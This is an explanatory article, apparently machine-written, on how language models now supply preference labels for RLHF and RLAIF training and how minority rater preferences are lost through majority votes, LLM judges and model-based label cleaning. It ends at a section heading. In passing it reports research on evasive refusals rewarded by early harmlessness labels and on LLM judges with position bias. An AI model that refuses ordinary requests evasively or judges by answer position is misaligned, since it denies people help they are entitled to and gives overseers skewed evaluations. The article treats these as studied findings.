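# Minority preferences lost when language models supply the preference labels for AI training

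## How preference labels train a model, and how language models came to supply them

A preference label records which of two answers to a prompt was judged better. Developers of AI assistants collect tens of thousands of these labels and train their models to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. People, usually paid crowdworkers, supplied the labels for the first assistants built this way. Now developers often prompt a second language model to choose instead. This saves a great deal of money, and the resulting assistants score about as well on the usual measures. It also changes whose judgment shapes the assistant, which matters most to people with uncommon preferences.

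A rater is a person who gives preference labels or scores answers for quality. A simulated annotator is a language model that does the same job. Training on raters' labels is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and training on a simulated annotator's labels is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

### From two answers to a reward

Developers start with a model that can only continue text. Patel (2025) points out in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* that such a model may answer a question with more questions, because its training text contains lists of questions. Developers first correct this by training the model on examples of questions with good answers. But good answers take people a long time to write, and Patel notes that picking the best response from a group is much easier than writing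 one.

Picking the better of two responses also works when nobody could write down the correct answer. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* gives the examples of judging which of two poems is better and which tone is kinder. Some labels concern facts instead. In PRISM, a dataset of human feedback from 75 countries, one participant compared replies to a question about the South African president and preferred the one naming Cyril Ramaphosa to the one naming Jacob Zuma. Both kinds of judgment are recorded in the same format.

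The standard pipeline then has four steps.

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. A rater picks one, and the developer stores the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.
3. The developer trains a reward model on many such records. This is usually a language model with a new final layer, so that it gives each answer a single number, the reward.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant toward answers with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as.

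Step 3 needs a rule that connects choices to numbers. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on ranking by paired comparison:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r_A − r_B), where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. The chance that a rater picks A depends only on the difference r_A − r_B, so adding the same amount to both rewards does not change that chance. It is 50 percent when the rewards are equal and about 95 percent when A's reward is higher by 3.

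Take a hundred raters and one prompt. A user asks whether to lend money to his brother. Answer A advises a written agreement with a date for repayment; answer B advises giving what he can spare and asking for no paper. Seventy raters prefer A and thirty prefer B. Fitting the reward model to these labels means finding the gap d that makes all hundred most probable, that is, the d at which

70 · log(logistic(d)) + 30 · log(1 − logistic(d))

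is largest. The maximum lies where logistic(d) = 0.70, so d = log(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. Answer A gets the higher reward, by a moderate margin.

That 0.85 is a fair summary of the split, but it fits two different groups of people. In one, each of the hundred raters wavers and would pick A seven times out of ten. In the other, seventy firmly prefer A and thirty firmly prefer B. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that the formula treats all raters as sharing one underlying preference. They add that real raters differ in expertise, attention and values, and that ignoring these differences can bias the reward.

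Suppose 70 of 100 people would prefer response A and 30 would prefer response B. Developers seldom have a hundred labels for one pair of responses. If one crowdworker labels the pair, there is a 30 percent chance that the record reads "B". If several raters label it and the developer keeps only the majority vote, the record reads "A" and omits the minority preference. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method, trains the assistant on the labels directly, without a separate reward model. It still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which assumes a shared preference.

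### The labeler changes

RLHF typically takes tens of thousands of human labels, and a developer that changes what it wants from a model has to collect new ones. Reducing this work was one motive for *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a project at the AI company Anthropic that still used human labels for helpfulness but not for harmlessness.

The method has two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answers prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. It criticizes each reply against a written principle and revises it, repeating this several times, and the developers train a fresh model on the revisions. In the second stage, this new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a separate "feedback model" is asked a multiple-choice question about which answer better fits one of 16 principles, drawn at random for each comparison. One principle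 asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities the feedback model assigns to the two options become the label. The reward model learned from 182,831 of these comparisons, mixed with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

Bai and colleagues kept the probabilities because soft labels, such as 0.7 against 0.3, led to much better results than ones and zeros. When they had the feedback model reason in writing first, its probabilities went to nearly 0 or 1, and they got the best results by forcing the probabilities into the range from 40 to 60 percent. This limit guards against overconfidence, which can distort the reward, but it doesn't reflect how people would have split. On the loan question, it would have turned a near-certain vote for A into 60 percent whether 70 or 99 of 100 raters agreed.

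Crowdworkers who compared the finished assistants found the ones trained on AI labels more harmless than those trained on human labels. The comparison was not quite even, because the human labels came from an earlier period, when workers simply chose the more harmless response and so probably rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that." The workers who judged the finished assistants were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The principles behind the AI labels were written with this newer goal in mind, which may explain some of their advantage. The episode also shows how much a developer's instructions determine in advance which responses labelers prefer, whether the labelers are people or models.

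In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) compared human and AI labels directly. They trained a small model, PaLM 2 Extra-Small, on three tasks, once with human labels and once with labels from the much larger PaLM 2 Large, and asked people to judge the results.

| Result, by human evaluation | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to those of the baseline | 73% | 71% |
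| Helpful dialogue preferred to the baseline's | 64% | 63% |
| Responses judged harmless (baseline 64%) | 76% | 88% |

The baseline is the same small model, already tuned on example answers but not yet on preferences. In direct comparisons between the model trained on AI labels and the one trained on human labels, evaluators preferred the AI-trained model's summaries half the time and its helpful dialogue 52 percent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. These figures are averages over evaluators, and a win rate of 50 percent would result whether everybody was indifferent between the two models or half the evaluators consistently favored one and half the other.

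Lee and colleagues also measured how often the simulated annotator's choice matched the recorded human choice. For summaries it matched 78 percent of the time, counting only examples on which the human rater had been highly confident. An earlier estimate for the same dataset put agreement between two humans at 73 to 77 percent, but the filter makes it hard to conclude that the model does as well as a person. On helpfulness and harmlessness, without that filter, the best figures were 69 and 72 percent.

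The loan question also shows a flaw in judging a labeler by how often it agrees with human raters. Two different raters drawn at random from the hundred give the same label about 58 percent of the time. A labeler that always chooses "A" matches a random rater 70 percent of the time. Its rate is about 12 points higher because it never agrees with the thirty raters in the minority.

### Where simulated annotators work now

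AI-labeled datasets soon became publicly available. UltraFeedback (2023), the best known of the early ones, offered a broad, inexpensive set of AI-generated feedback. In *Lecture 7* of the same course, Lambert credits it with starting the wave of DPO training. He says that AI feedback became practical only with GPT-4-class models, because GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 2 were not reliable enough to supervise data, and that it became the default after some early debate.

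Lambert writes that academic work finds AI preference labels comparable to human ones, yet the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. He names no laboratory and gives no figures, so this is an informed observer's impression. It is consistent with *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025), which describes RLHF as still dominant for alignment and says AI feedback "replaces or augments" it. Developers use both human and AI labels, but mostly don't disclose the proportions.

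A simulated annotator can enter the process at several points:

- Labeling new pairs. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, had one open model write both answers and another, Qwen-3-32B, judge each pair 32 times with the order shuffled. The majority of the 32 votes became the label.
- Overwriting labels that people have already given. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) starts from 155,577 human choices collected by Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers, and builds a second copy in which an LLM judge (a simulated annotator prompted to pick a winner or give a score) supplies every label. Wherever a visitor chose B and the judge chose A, the copy reads "A".
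- Scoring answers during reinforcement learning, with no reward model in between. In one of Lee and colleagues' variants the language model rates each answer from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average of the ten scores weighted by the probability it gives to each. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used a judge differently for its Composer 2.5 model, according to Lambert: the judge checks the model's work against a list of common bugs and inserts a hint where it finds one, and the model learns to get there without the hint.
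- Judging the finished model. Human evaluation remains the gold standard, Liu and colleagues write, but it costs so much that many benchmarks now rely partly or wholly on LLM judges.

The same kind of model may write the labels and then grade the assistant trained on them, so the grader may miss the same preferences the labeler missed.

### Low noise, high bias

The first argument for AI feedback is its low price. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs between $1 and $10 or more, and an AI label less than a cent. Banerjee and colleagues estimate $1.30 for a human label and one to two cents for an AI one. To compare the two at equal budgets, they trained three open models at each level of spending. Synthetic data (answers and labels both from models) brought most of its gains within the first few hundred dollars. On helpfulness, the best human dataset caught up only at $13,000,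 where it overtook synthetic data for two of the three models. On summarization, human data was still behind at that level of spending. An LLM judge scored all of these results, and the check on that judge was 100 comparisons labeled by two of the paper's authors, so the study is good evidence about cost but weaker evidence about what people want.

Language models also label faster than people do. A developer that rewrites a principle can relabel its whole dataset without hiring anyone, and a small laboratory can run experiments that only large ones could once afford.

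Model judges can also be consistent. In Banerjee and colleagues' data, an average of 92 percent of the judge's 32 votes on a helpfulness pair went the same way, and 88 percent on a summarization pair. The two human authors agreed with each other on 80 percent of helpfulness comparisons and 60 percent of summarization ones. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the judge's measure how often one model repeats its own verdict and the humans' measure how often two people agree. A person asked the same question 32 times might be just as consistent. A consistent judge can also be wrong. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, cite two judges in commercial use whose verdicts hardly changed on a repeat run but depended heavily on the position in which an answer appeared.

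Lambert reports a rule of thumb from the early debates that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels averages out noise, which is random scatter, but not bias, which is a consistent lean in one direction.

If the seventy-thirty split on the loan question holds in a large population and a developer asks 25 people, the share choosing A will typically miss the true 70 percent by about nine points. If the developer instead collects 25 answers from a simulated annotator that picks A 95 times in 100, the share will typically vary by only about four points, but around 95 percent. With 2,500 answers from each source, the typical human error falls below one point, while the simulated share settles near 95 percent, 25 points too high. More simulated labels do not correct this error, and their consistency makes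 it hard to notice.

Human labels are "low bias" only relative to the people a developer hired and the instructions they worked under, as the evasive answers in Anthropic's data showed. Their "high noise" includes careless clicks, but it also includes the labels of the thirty raters who would give the same answer tomorrow, and the rule offers no way to tell whether those labels are errors or settled preferences. Lee and colleagues also warned that AI feedback can transfer a labeler's biases into the trained model and amplify them. They wrote that trained human experts should remain the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

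In Liu and colleagues' notation, AI feedback replaces the probability that a human prefers A with the probability that a model does. The human probability can be traced, at least in principle, to identifiable people, whereas the model's comes from training text, earlier rounds of tuning and a prompt that somebody wrote. Bai and colleagues conceded that they had chosen their 16 principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and thought a larger set of stakeholders should redo them. Lyu and Rahmani add that the dataset keeps a judge's verdict but not the smaller decisions behind it, so asking again yields another verdict but no account of how the judge reached it. When a simulated annotator picks answer A on the loan question, the label may reflect the view of the seventy, of the developer who wrote the annotator's instructions, or of nobody among the hundred, and it looks the same in each case.

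## Dissenting labels as noise, error or minority preference

Thirty raters chose answer B, the gift without paperwork, on the loan question. Their labels don't show which of them chose it by mistake and which hold a settled view.

A minority preference is a stable, reasoned preference that fewer than half of the raters hold, whoever they are. "Stable" means that the rater would make the same choice again under the same conditions. "Reasoned" means that something about the two answers moves the rater, even if the rater can't put it into words very well. A "B" label can also have other origins:

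- A slip. The rater meant to click A, or mixed up the two answers.
- A factual error. The rater believes, wrongly, that a written agreement between relatives has no legal force, and would pick A on learning otherwise.
- An ambiguous prompt. The user doesn't mention what the money is for. One rater imagines a hospital bill and another a business venture, and they pick different answers although they might agree about either case.
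- Bad faith. The rater earns money per item and clicks without reading, or mislabels on purpose.

The majority can also be wrong. If answer A contained a false claim about tax law and only the thirty dissenters noticed it, their label would be the better one.

Holding a minority preference is also different from belonging to a demographic minority. The thirty may come from every age group and religion, and a member of a small community may side with the seventy on most questions. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often minority raters side with the majority. It took the labels of a given cultural minority and removed those that a general-purpose reward model already agreed with. Between a third and a half of the labels remained, so the minority raters had agreed with the general model on half to two-thirds of them.

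### How much of the dissent could be careless

Suppose twenty of the hundred raters click at random. About ten choose A and ten choose B, which leaves eighty attentive raters split sixty to twenty. The real minority is then 25 percent, a little below the recorded 30 percent. The random clicks make up a third of the B labels but only a seventh of the A labels, because clicks that split evenly are always a larger share of the smaller side. When the recorded minority is tiny, random clicks can account for all of it. If six raters in a hundred click at random, about three will choose B even if nobody prefers it.

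This is the best reason to be suspicious of rare dissent, but it doesn't justify deleting it, because by the same arithmetic twenty attentive people chose B on the loan question.

### Tests for a considered preference

The most direct test for noise is to ask the raters again. If all hundred judge the loan question a second time, the twenty attentive raters who chose B choose it again, and about five of the ten who chose B at random do so by chance. About 25 of the thirty B labels are therefore repeated, along with about 65 of the seventy A labels. The minority looks less reliable than the majority (83 percent repeated against 93), although attentive raters on both sides are equally consistent. B's share of the repeated labels is 28 percent, and further rounds would bring it down toward 25.

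Real raters repeat themselves less than this. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. The rate was 73.9 percent when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6 percent when they had called it slightly better. If every choice were either fixed or random, a 68 percent repeat rate would mean that only about 36 percent were fixed. That model is crude and ten people is a small sample, but slight preferences in particular look like weak evidence of what somebody wants. The researchers then tested their models only on strong preferences, which also excluded any slight preferences that were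 real.

A rater who fails the repeat test may have changed their mind rather than made a mistake. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, asked experts to rescore business proposals about three months after first scoring them. Only 37.5 percent of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. The reported shares are all multiples of an eighth, which suggests few cases. If the interval is short, raters may look consistent only because they remember their first answers.

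Developers can also ask for reasons. Lin and colleagues had their nine experts write down their criteria in a questionnaire after scoring, then used the criteria to adjust a language model to score as each expert did. For seven of the nine, the model was less accurate with the criteria added than with only the expert's professional background. The experts may judge partly by feel, or they may have made up tidy reasons afterward. Either way, how well someone explains a preference doesn't prove whether it is real.

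*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset in which four people judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained each judgment. A classifier trained to identify which of the four had produced a given label and explanation was right 57.3 percent of the time from a single item, compared with 25 percent for guessing. When fifty items by the same person were averaged together, it was right 96.4 percent of the time. Some of what it recognized was probably writing habit, and the task involves little that people care deeply about. Still, each rater's individual pattern was clear across many judgments and faint in any single one, and preference datasets often keep only a single judgment.

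Another test is whether other people make the same choice for the same reasons. If a dozen of the thirty write that asking a brother for paper would insult him, their labels describe a position that a model could learn. Comparing reasons can also expose a fault in the question. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the word "helpful", which one rater takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each would give the same labels if asked again, but they disagree about what the instructions mean, and better instructions might end the disagreement.

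But people can share a mistake or bad working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that long exposure to distressing material shifts what raters reward, and in the same direction for everybody on the same contract. Their labels would then agree with one another, and might even repeat from day to day, without showing what the raters would prefer when rested. So far this is a hypothesis, and the paper includes an audit plan but no measurements.

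Developers can catch some careless work without looking at raters' opinions. For example, shuffling the order of the answers exposes a rater who always clicks the left one. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of 972 judgments for failed attention checks, incomplete answers or other odd behavior. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how raters read the answers and found that those who went back and forth between the two at least twice disagreed with other raters more often. The paper interprets this as a sign of indecision, but it might equally show that some pairs are hard.

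### What raters disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied disagreement in two datasets where several people had judged every item. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, mostly to requests from real users. Four raters judged each pair and marked their preferred answer as slightly or significantly better, or called a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five raters scored each answer for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues counted a difference of one point as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one. MultiPref's 189 raters came through Prolific, a recruitment site for research participants, and HelpSteer2's roughly 1,000 through the data company Scale AI. All were fluent in English, and HelpSteer2's were all based in the United States.

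They define a diverging preference as a pair on which raters preferred opposite answers, excluding pairs where every label was a tie or a slight preference. Diverging preferences made up 39 percent of MultiPref and 24 percent of HelpSteer2. In 11 percent of MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who found it significantly better.

Four raters are too few to reveal every contested item. If the loan question went to four people drawn from a large population that splits seventy to thirty, all four would agree about 25 percent of the time (0.7⁴ + 0.3⁴). With a ninety-to-ten split, they would agree about 66 percent of the time. Small panels therefore miss minority preferences, while careless clicks add false disagreements, and the two errors shift the 39 percent in opposite directions by unknown amounts.

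Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging items from each dataset to find out why raters disagreed, and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then labeled 50 new items from each dataset to test whether they could apply the list consistently. The shares below refer to diverging items.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": one answer describes itself, the other acts as the server | 20% | 22% |
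| Verbosity | Gold or silver necklace as a gift, in 356 words or 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two Chinese hot pots compared in a numbered list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the manner of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Schrödinger's cat, explained at two levels | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | Whether to describe physical discipline for a pet | 16% | 0% |
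| Refusal for lack of ability | A garbled sum: one answer gives up, the other guesses at the meaning | 4% | 4% |
| Complying against refusing | Ideas for a game about overthrowing the U.S. government | 5% | 4% |
| Two styles of refusal | A prompt with a prejudiced premise, corrected in two ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | A wrong method for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160 percent because one item can have several causes. MultiPref includes prompts from a collection meant to test for harmful answers, which probably explains why it has so many more disputes over refusals.

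Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt influenced over 75 percent of the disagreements, and that most disagreements reflect individual taste, not rater error. The evidence is good but indirect, because they inferred the causes from reading the answers and did not ask the raters. Two answers may clearly differ in length, for example, on an item where the dissenter misclicked. The three of them also agreed only moderately when they applied their own list of causes (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.68 on one dataset and 0.62 on the other, where 1 would be perfect).

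The 14 and 24 percent that involve errors also need care, because the errors are in the answers being rated. One rater may spot a hallucinated fact that the other three miss, or all four may spot it and weigh it differently. In some of these items, the lone dissenter will be the only rater who read closely. Together, the items make up between 5 and 6 percent of each whole dataset.

Underspecified prompts account for about a fifth of diverging items, and counting votes is the wrong remedy for them, since an assistant could ask what the user meant. Minority preferences are most likely to be found in disagreements over style. A rater who wants a 53-word answer about necklaces when most want 356 words has not made a mistake. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favored one answer about as decisively on diverging items as on agreed ones, and that LLM judges picked a winner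 about as often on both.

### Keeping disagreement for its own sake

Researchers in language technology call legitimate disagreement among raters "human label variation". According to Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, early researchers treated it as noise and tried to remove it, while later ones found that models could learn from it and treated it as a signal. Xu and colleagues argue that developers of AI assistants should now treat it as a *Selbstzweck*, an end in itself.

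Their argument starts from the purpose of a preference dataset, which is to record judgments about which answer is better. Reasonable people weigh accuracy, brevity and warmth differently, so merging their labels produces a consensus that never existed, and assistants then spread it to a very large public. Valuing this variation as an end in itself, and not only as a useful signal, has practical consequences, because a developer who values it only for improving a benchmark has no reason to keep it when the benchmark stops improving.

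Xu and colleagues recommend that developers recruit raters as a survey organization would and publish every rater's label. Where a system must give one answer, they point to courts, which issue a single binding ruling and put the dissenting opinions on record. The loan question closely resembles an example they cite from another task. Asked whether "Advances in electronics come in waves" follows from a sentence about technological advances in general, 82 of 100 people said yes, 17 were undecided and one saw a contradiction. They disagreed over whether the general claim covers electronics, which is a reasonable thing to disagree about.

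This position doesn't protect labels that result from sloppy work, misread instructions or faulty interfaces. Xu and colleagues treat these as plain error, which developers should reduce with training and clearer guidelines. They also concede that nobody can yet reliably separate error from legitimate variation, even with the help of written reasons, so it can be unclear which labels the position protects.

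Drawing on sixty years of survey research, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers debate how to combine people's preferences before checking that the labels record preferences at all. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse showed that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question at different times. They had no opinion and supplied one out of politeness. Ghafouri and colleagues call such a response a non-attitude, and their examples include a rater who gives wildly different scores to a routine greeting. They distinguish non-attitudes from genuine preferences, preferences that raters form on the spot, and artifacts of the measuring process. They would exclude or downweight only the non-attitudes. An on-the-spot preference still carries some information, because a rater who picks A in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference that a developer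 can defensibly train on.

For the many labels that nobody has tested, the choice between the two positions depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the loan question with twenty random clickers, the attentive raters alone split sixty to twenty, which would give a reward gap of log(60/20), about 1.10. Keeping the random clicks shrinks the gap to the 0.85 computed earlier, and answer A still wins. Deleting all thirty B labels as noise leaves seventy to zero. No finite gap then fits best, because every increase makes the labels more probable, so the gap grows until some technical limit in training stops it. On these numbers, keeping the noise distorts the gap much less than deleting every dissenting label.

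But this works only if careless raters err evenly in both directions, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent ratings leaned one way in data from PRISM and from PluriHarms, a collection of harm ratings. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts, and average ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. This doesn't establish that the remaining raters are right. They may also differ from the people removed in education, language or familiarity with rating scales, so filtering by consistency could remove a viewpoint as a side effect. A developer would have to compare the two groups to find out.

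### Cleaning labels with models

In practice developers rarely ask raters twice. It is much cheaper to have models look for bad labels. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data, some of which simply select better prompts. The ones that matter here challenge the human label directly:

- An LLM judge, in this case GPT-4o, scores both answers. If the answer that the rater rejected gets the higher score, the method marks the label as incorrect.
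- A committee of six publicly available reward models votes. Under the majority rule, a label is incorrect when more than half of them score the rejected answer higher. Under the unanimous rule, all six must do so.
- Eight reward models, trained on the dataset itself, score every pair. The method marks a fixed share of labels, from 10 to 40 percent, on which the chosen answer beats the rejected one by the least or loses to it.

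The developer then removes the marked records or flips their labels, so that "B" becomes "A". Yeh and Li trained the model Llama3-8B on each cleaned version of four datasets. One of these, UltraFeedback, originally had AI labels. They measured the results with a reward model that had not been used in the cleaning.

| Average reward after training | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
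|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| LLM judge, labels removed | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| LLM judge, labels flipped | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Committee majority, labels removed | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Committee majority, labels flipped | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Removing the labels that a majority of the committee rejects raised the reward on all four datasets. GPT-4o compared answers to 200 test prompts and judged the model trained on cleaned data at least as good as the one trained on uncleaned data 65 to 77 percent of the time. The gains held for most of the other training methods and base models that Yeh and Li tried, but with one method on HelpSteer2 the reward fell from 6.92 to 4.31.

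Flipping labels mostly did harm, for a reason that supports the view that much dissent is noise. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 items that the committee had marked and 50 it had kept. Many of the marked items had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions with no products supplied. For these, neither answer was worth preferring, so reversing the label achieved nothing. Yeh and Li also found marked items whose labels were correct.

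On the loan question, the committee's rule would work differently from a repeat test. Suppose four of the six reward models score answer A higher. The rule then marks all thirty B labels as incorrect, whether the rater made a mistake or thought about it for ten minutes, and marks none of the A labels, including the ten that came from random clicks. Removing the marked labels leaves seventy for A and none for B, while flipping them makes it a hundred to zero. Most datasets hold only one label per pair, so the loss would be hard to notice. The deletions would be scattered over many similar questions, wherever a rater advised against paperwork and most of the models scored it higher.

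Yeh and Li credit the committee's success to its diversity, since six models are less prone to any one model's bias. That helps where the models err in different ways. If all six learned from data in which most raters preferred written agreements or long answers, they will outvote the dissenters together. The unanimous rule would leave more dissenting labels intact, but it improved the reward on only one of the four datasets, so a developer who follows the benchmark will prefer the harsher rule.

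The benchmark can't measure this loss either, because a reward model or GPT-4o does the scoring. An assistant that no longer serves the thirty loses points only if the scorer happens to rate their preferred answers higher. Yeh and Li checked GPT-4o against people on 50 items and report close agreement. Like the win rates of AI-trained assistants, that check shows how well the judge matches typical opinion.

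Yeh and Li define the task in a way that leaves no room for minority preferences. They model a dataset as a mixture of reliable and unreliable records, and call a label unreliable when the other answer is the "genuinely preferable" one. Every pair then has a single correct winner, so when people split 70 to 30, one group must be wrong. They find that removing 20 to 30 percent of the data works best, and note that this fits earlier estimates of the noise in such datasets. It is also close to the share of items on which Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences. The similar figures don't prove that the noise is minority preference, but those estimates treat a label as noise when a reward model disagrees with it, and a reward model also disagrees with minority preferences. Yeh and Li acknowledge that without a ground truth they can't measure how often their methods mark a good label as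 bad.

Some cleaning happens before a dataset is released. The original public release of HelpSteer2, with about 10,000 samples, left out samples on which annotators strongly disagreed. Zhang and colleagues could study the omitted samples only because the dataset's creators supported releasing the individual labels. Anyone who trained on the original release used data in which annotators appear to agree more than they did.

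*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* keeps a minority rater's label because the general reward model disagrees with it, taking the disagreement as a sign of a distinct cultural preference, whereas Yeh and Li's committee discards labels that reward models disagree with. The paper's filter will also keep accidental errors such as misclicks, since they disagree with the general model too. Disagreement with a model shows that a label is unusual, but telling whether it is an error or a minority preference takes evidence about the rater.

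*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a project on robots that act unprompted around people, shows one way to collect that evidence. Every participant judged the same 20 scenarios twice, and the researchers weighted each person's choices by how often the two answers matched. A rater who disagrees with everyone else but always gives the same answer keeps full weight, while one who agrees with the majority only by chance loses some. This method requires each person to repeat 20 judgments, and few preference datasets include such repeats.

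## Whether simulated annotators disagree where people disagree

Most preference datasets contain little information about which questions people disagree on. Simulated annotators are cheap enough for a developer to question many times. If they disagreed on the same questions as people do, the developer could find these questions without hiring human annotators.

For the loan question, a developer can measure the repeat spread by asking one model a hundred times, and the model spread by asking a hundred different models once each. The human spread is the seventy-to-thirty division among the hundred raters. The repeat spread comes from chance in how the model picks its words, and the developer sets the amount of chance with a parameter called temperature. The model spread comes from differences in size, training text and tuning. The human spread comes from people's values and circumstances,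 and from their slips and misreadings.

One person's repeated answers don't show how a population divides, but a language model's might, because it learns from text by a great many people. If 70 percent of people prefer answer A, a model that had learned this could put 70 percent of its probability on A. But the tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant tends to shift more of the probability onto the most likely answer.

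Two groups can also disagree equally often about different things. Suppose people split evenly on the first five of ten questions and agree completely on the other five, while a panel of models does the reverse. Averaged over the ten questions, two people drawn at random agree 75 percent of the time, and so do two models. A developer who used the panel to find contested questions would pick the five on which people agree. An overall agreement rate therefore can't show whether models disagree where people do, which requires comparing the two groups question by question.

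### One model asked many times

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that a judge's repeated verdicts were 86 percent consistent at a temperature of 1.0, while different judges agreed with each other 76 percent of the time. It cites earlier figures for agreement between people of 81 percent in a controlled setting and 66 percent on Arena. As with Banerjee and colleagues' judge, the 86 percent measures one model's consistency with itself, so it isn't comparable with agreement between people. A developer can also raise or lower that figure by changing the temperature, which has no effect on how much people agree.

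According to the paper, averaging over many runs does not always remove a judge's bias toward the answer shown first. If the order were shuffled, a judge that always picked the first answer to the loan question would produce a fifty-fifty split that reflects no view about brothers or money.

A judge can also predict an even split for two reasons. It may correctly predict that people divide evenly, or it may predict that they all agree but be uncertain which answer they choose. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) calls the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric (a property of the question) and the second epistemic (a gap in the judge's knowledge). The entropy of the judge's predicted distribution, which measures how spread out it is, equals the sum of the two. It is one bit in both cases, so entropy alone doesn't show which kind of uncertainty the judge has.

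To separate them, the researchers used labels already collected to fit a small regression that estimates how far to trust the judge on each item. When they tested it on dice whose true bias and pool disagreement they knew, the method recovered the two components, and the judge's stated confidence did not predict its actual error. On real sentence pairs with many human labels each, the epistemic part was a better guide than total uncertainty to where to spend a labeling budget, but no better than a simpler rule based on counts. The regression needs existing labels to learn from, so the judge's own uncertainty is not enough to reveal disagreement among people.

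### A single verdict on a divided pair

Developers often ask a judge only once. Zhang and colleagues tested whether that single verdict changes when people disagree. They used the judge prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark, which lets the judge declare a tie, and counted how often the judge named a winner.

| How raters had judged the pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 73.1% | 64.6% |
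| Most called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging preferences | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge named a winner as often when raters took opposite sides as when they agreed, but much less often when most raters saw a tie. Its verdicts therefore reflect whether two answers are about equally good, but not whether people hold opposing views of them. The result on HelpSteer2 is weaker. The judge showed some sensitivity to disagreement there, naming a winner about seven percentage points less often on pairs where raters diverged, but this gap disappears on the most sharply contested pairs.

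Zhang and colleagues hold that an ideal judge would call a tie when raters diverge on a pair of responses. This is disputable, because most raters prefer A on the loan question, and a judge that picks A is right about the majority. But its verdict would be the same if all hundred raters had chosen A.

The judge also favored certain kinds of answers when people disagreed. On diverging pairs where one answer complied with a risky request and the other refused, the complying answer won 68 percent of the time and lost 18 percent. When both answers refused, those that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77 percent of the time, and those that flatly said they couldn't comply won 22 percent. On vague prompts, answers that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, and answers that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. An assistant that asked what the brother's loan was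 for would probably score lower.

Divided raters can still lean toward compliance, so part of that 68 percent may reflect the majority's preference. A second result is harder to explain this way. Zhang and colleagues searched WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests scored by a language model, for the 50 prompts most likely to divide people. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge scored the complying answer higher every time. In six others, a model asked for clarification, and that response lost five times. The set is small, but a judge that reflected a divided public would sometimes have favored the refusal.

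### Different models on the same pairs

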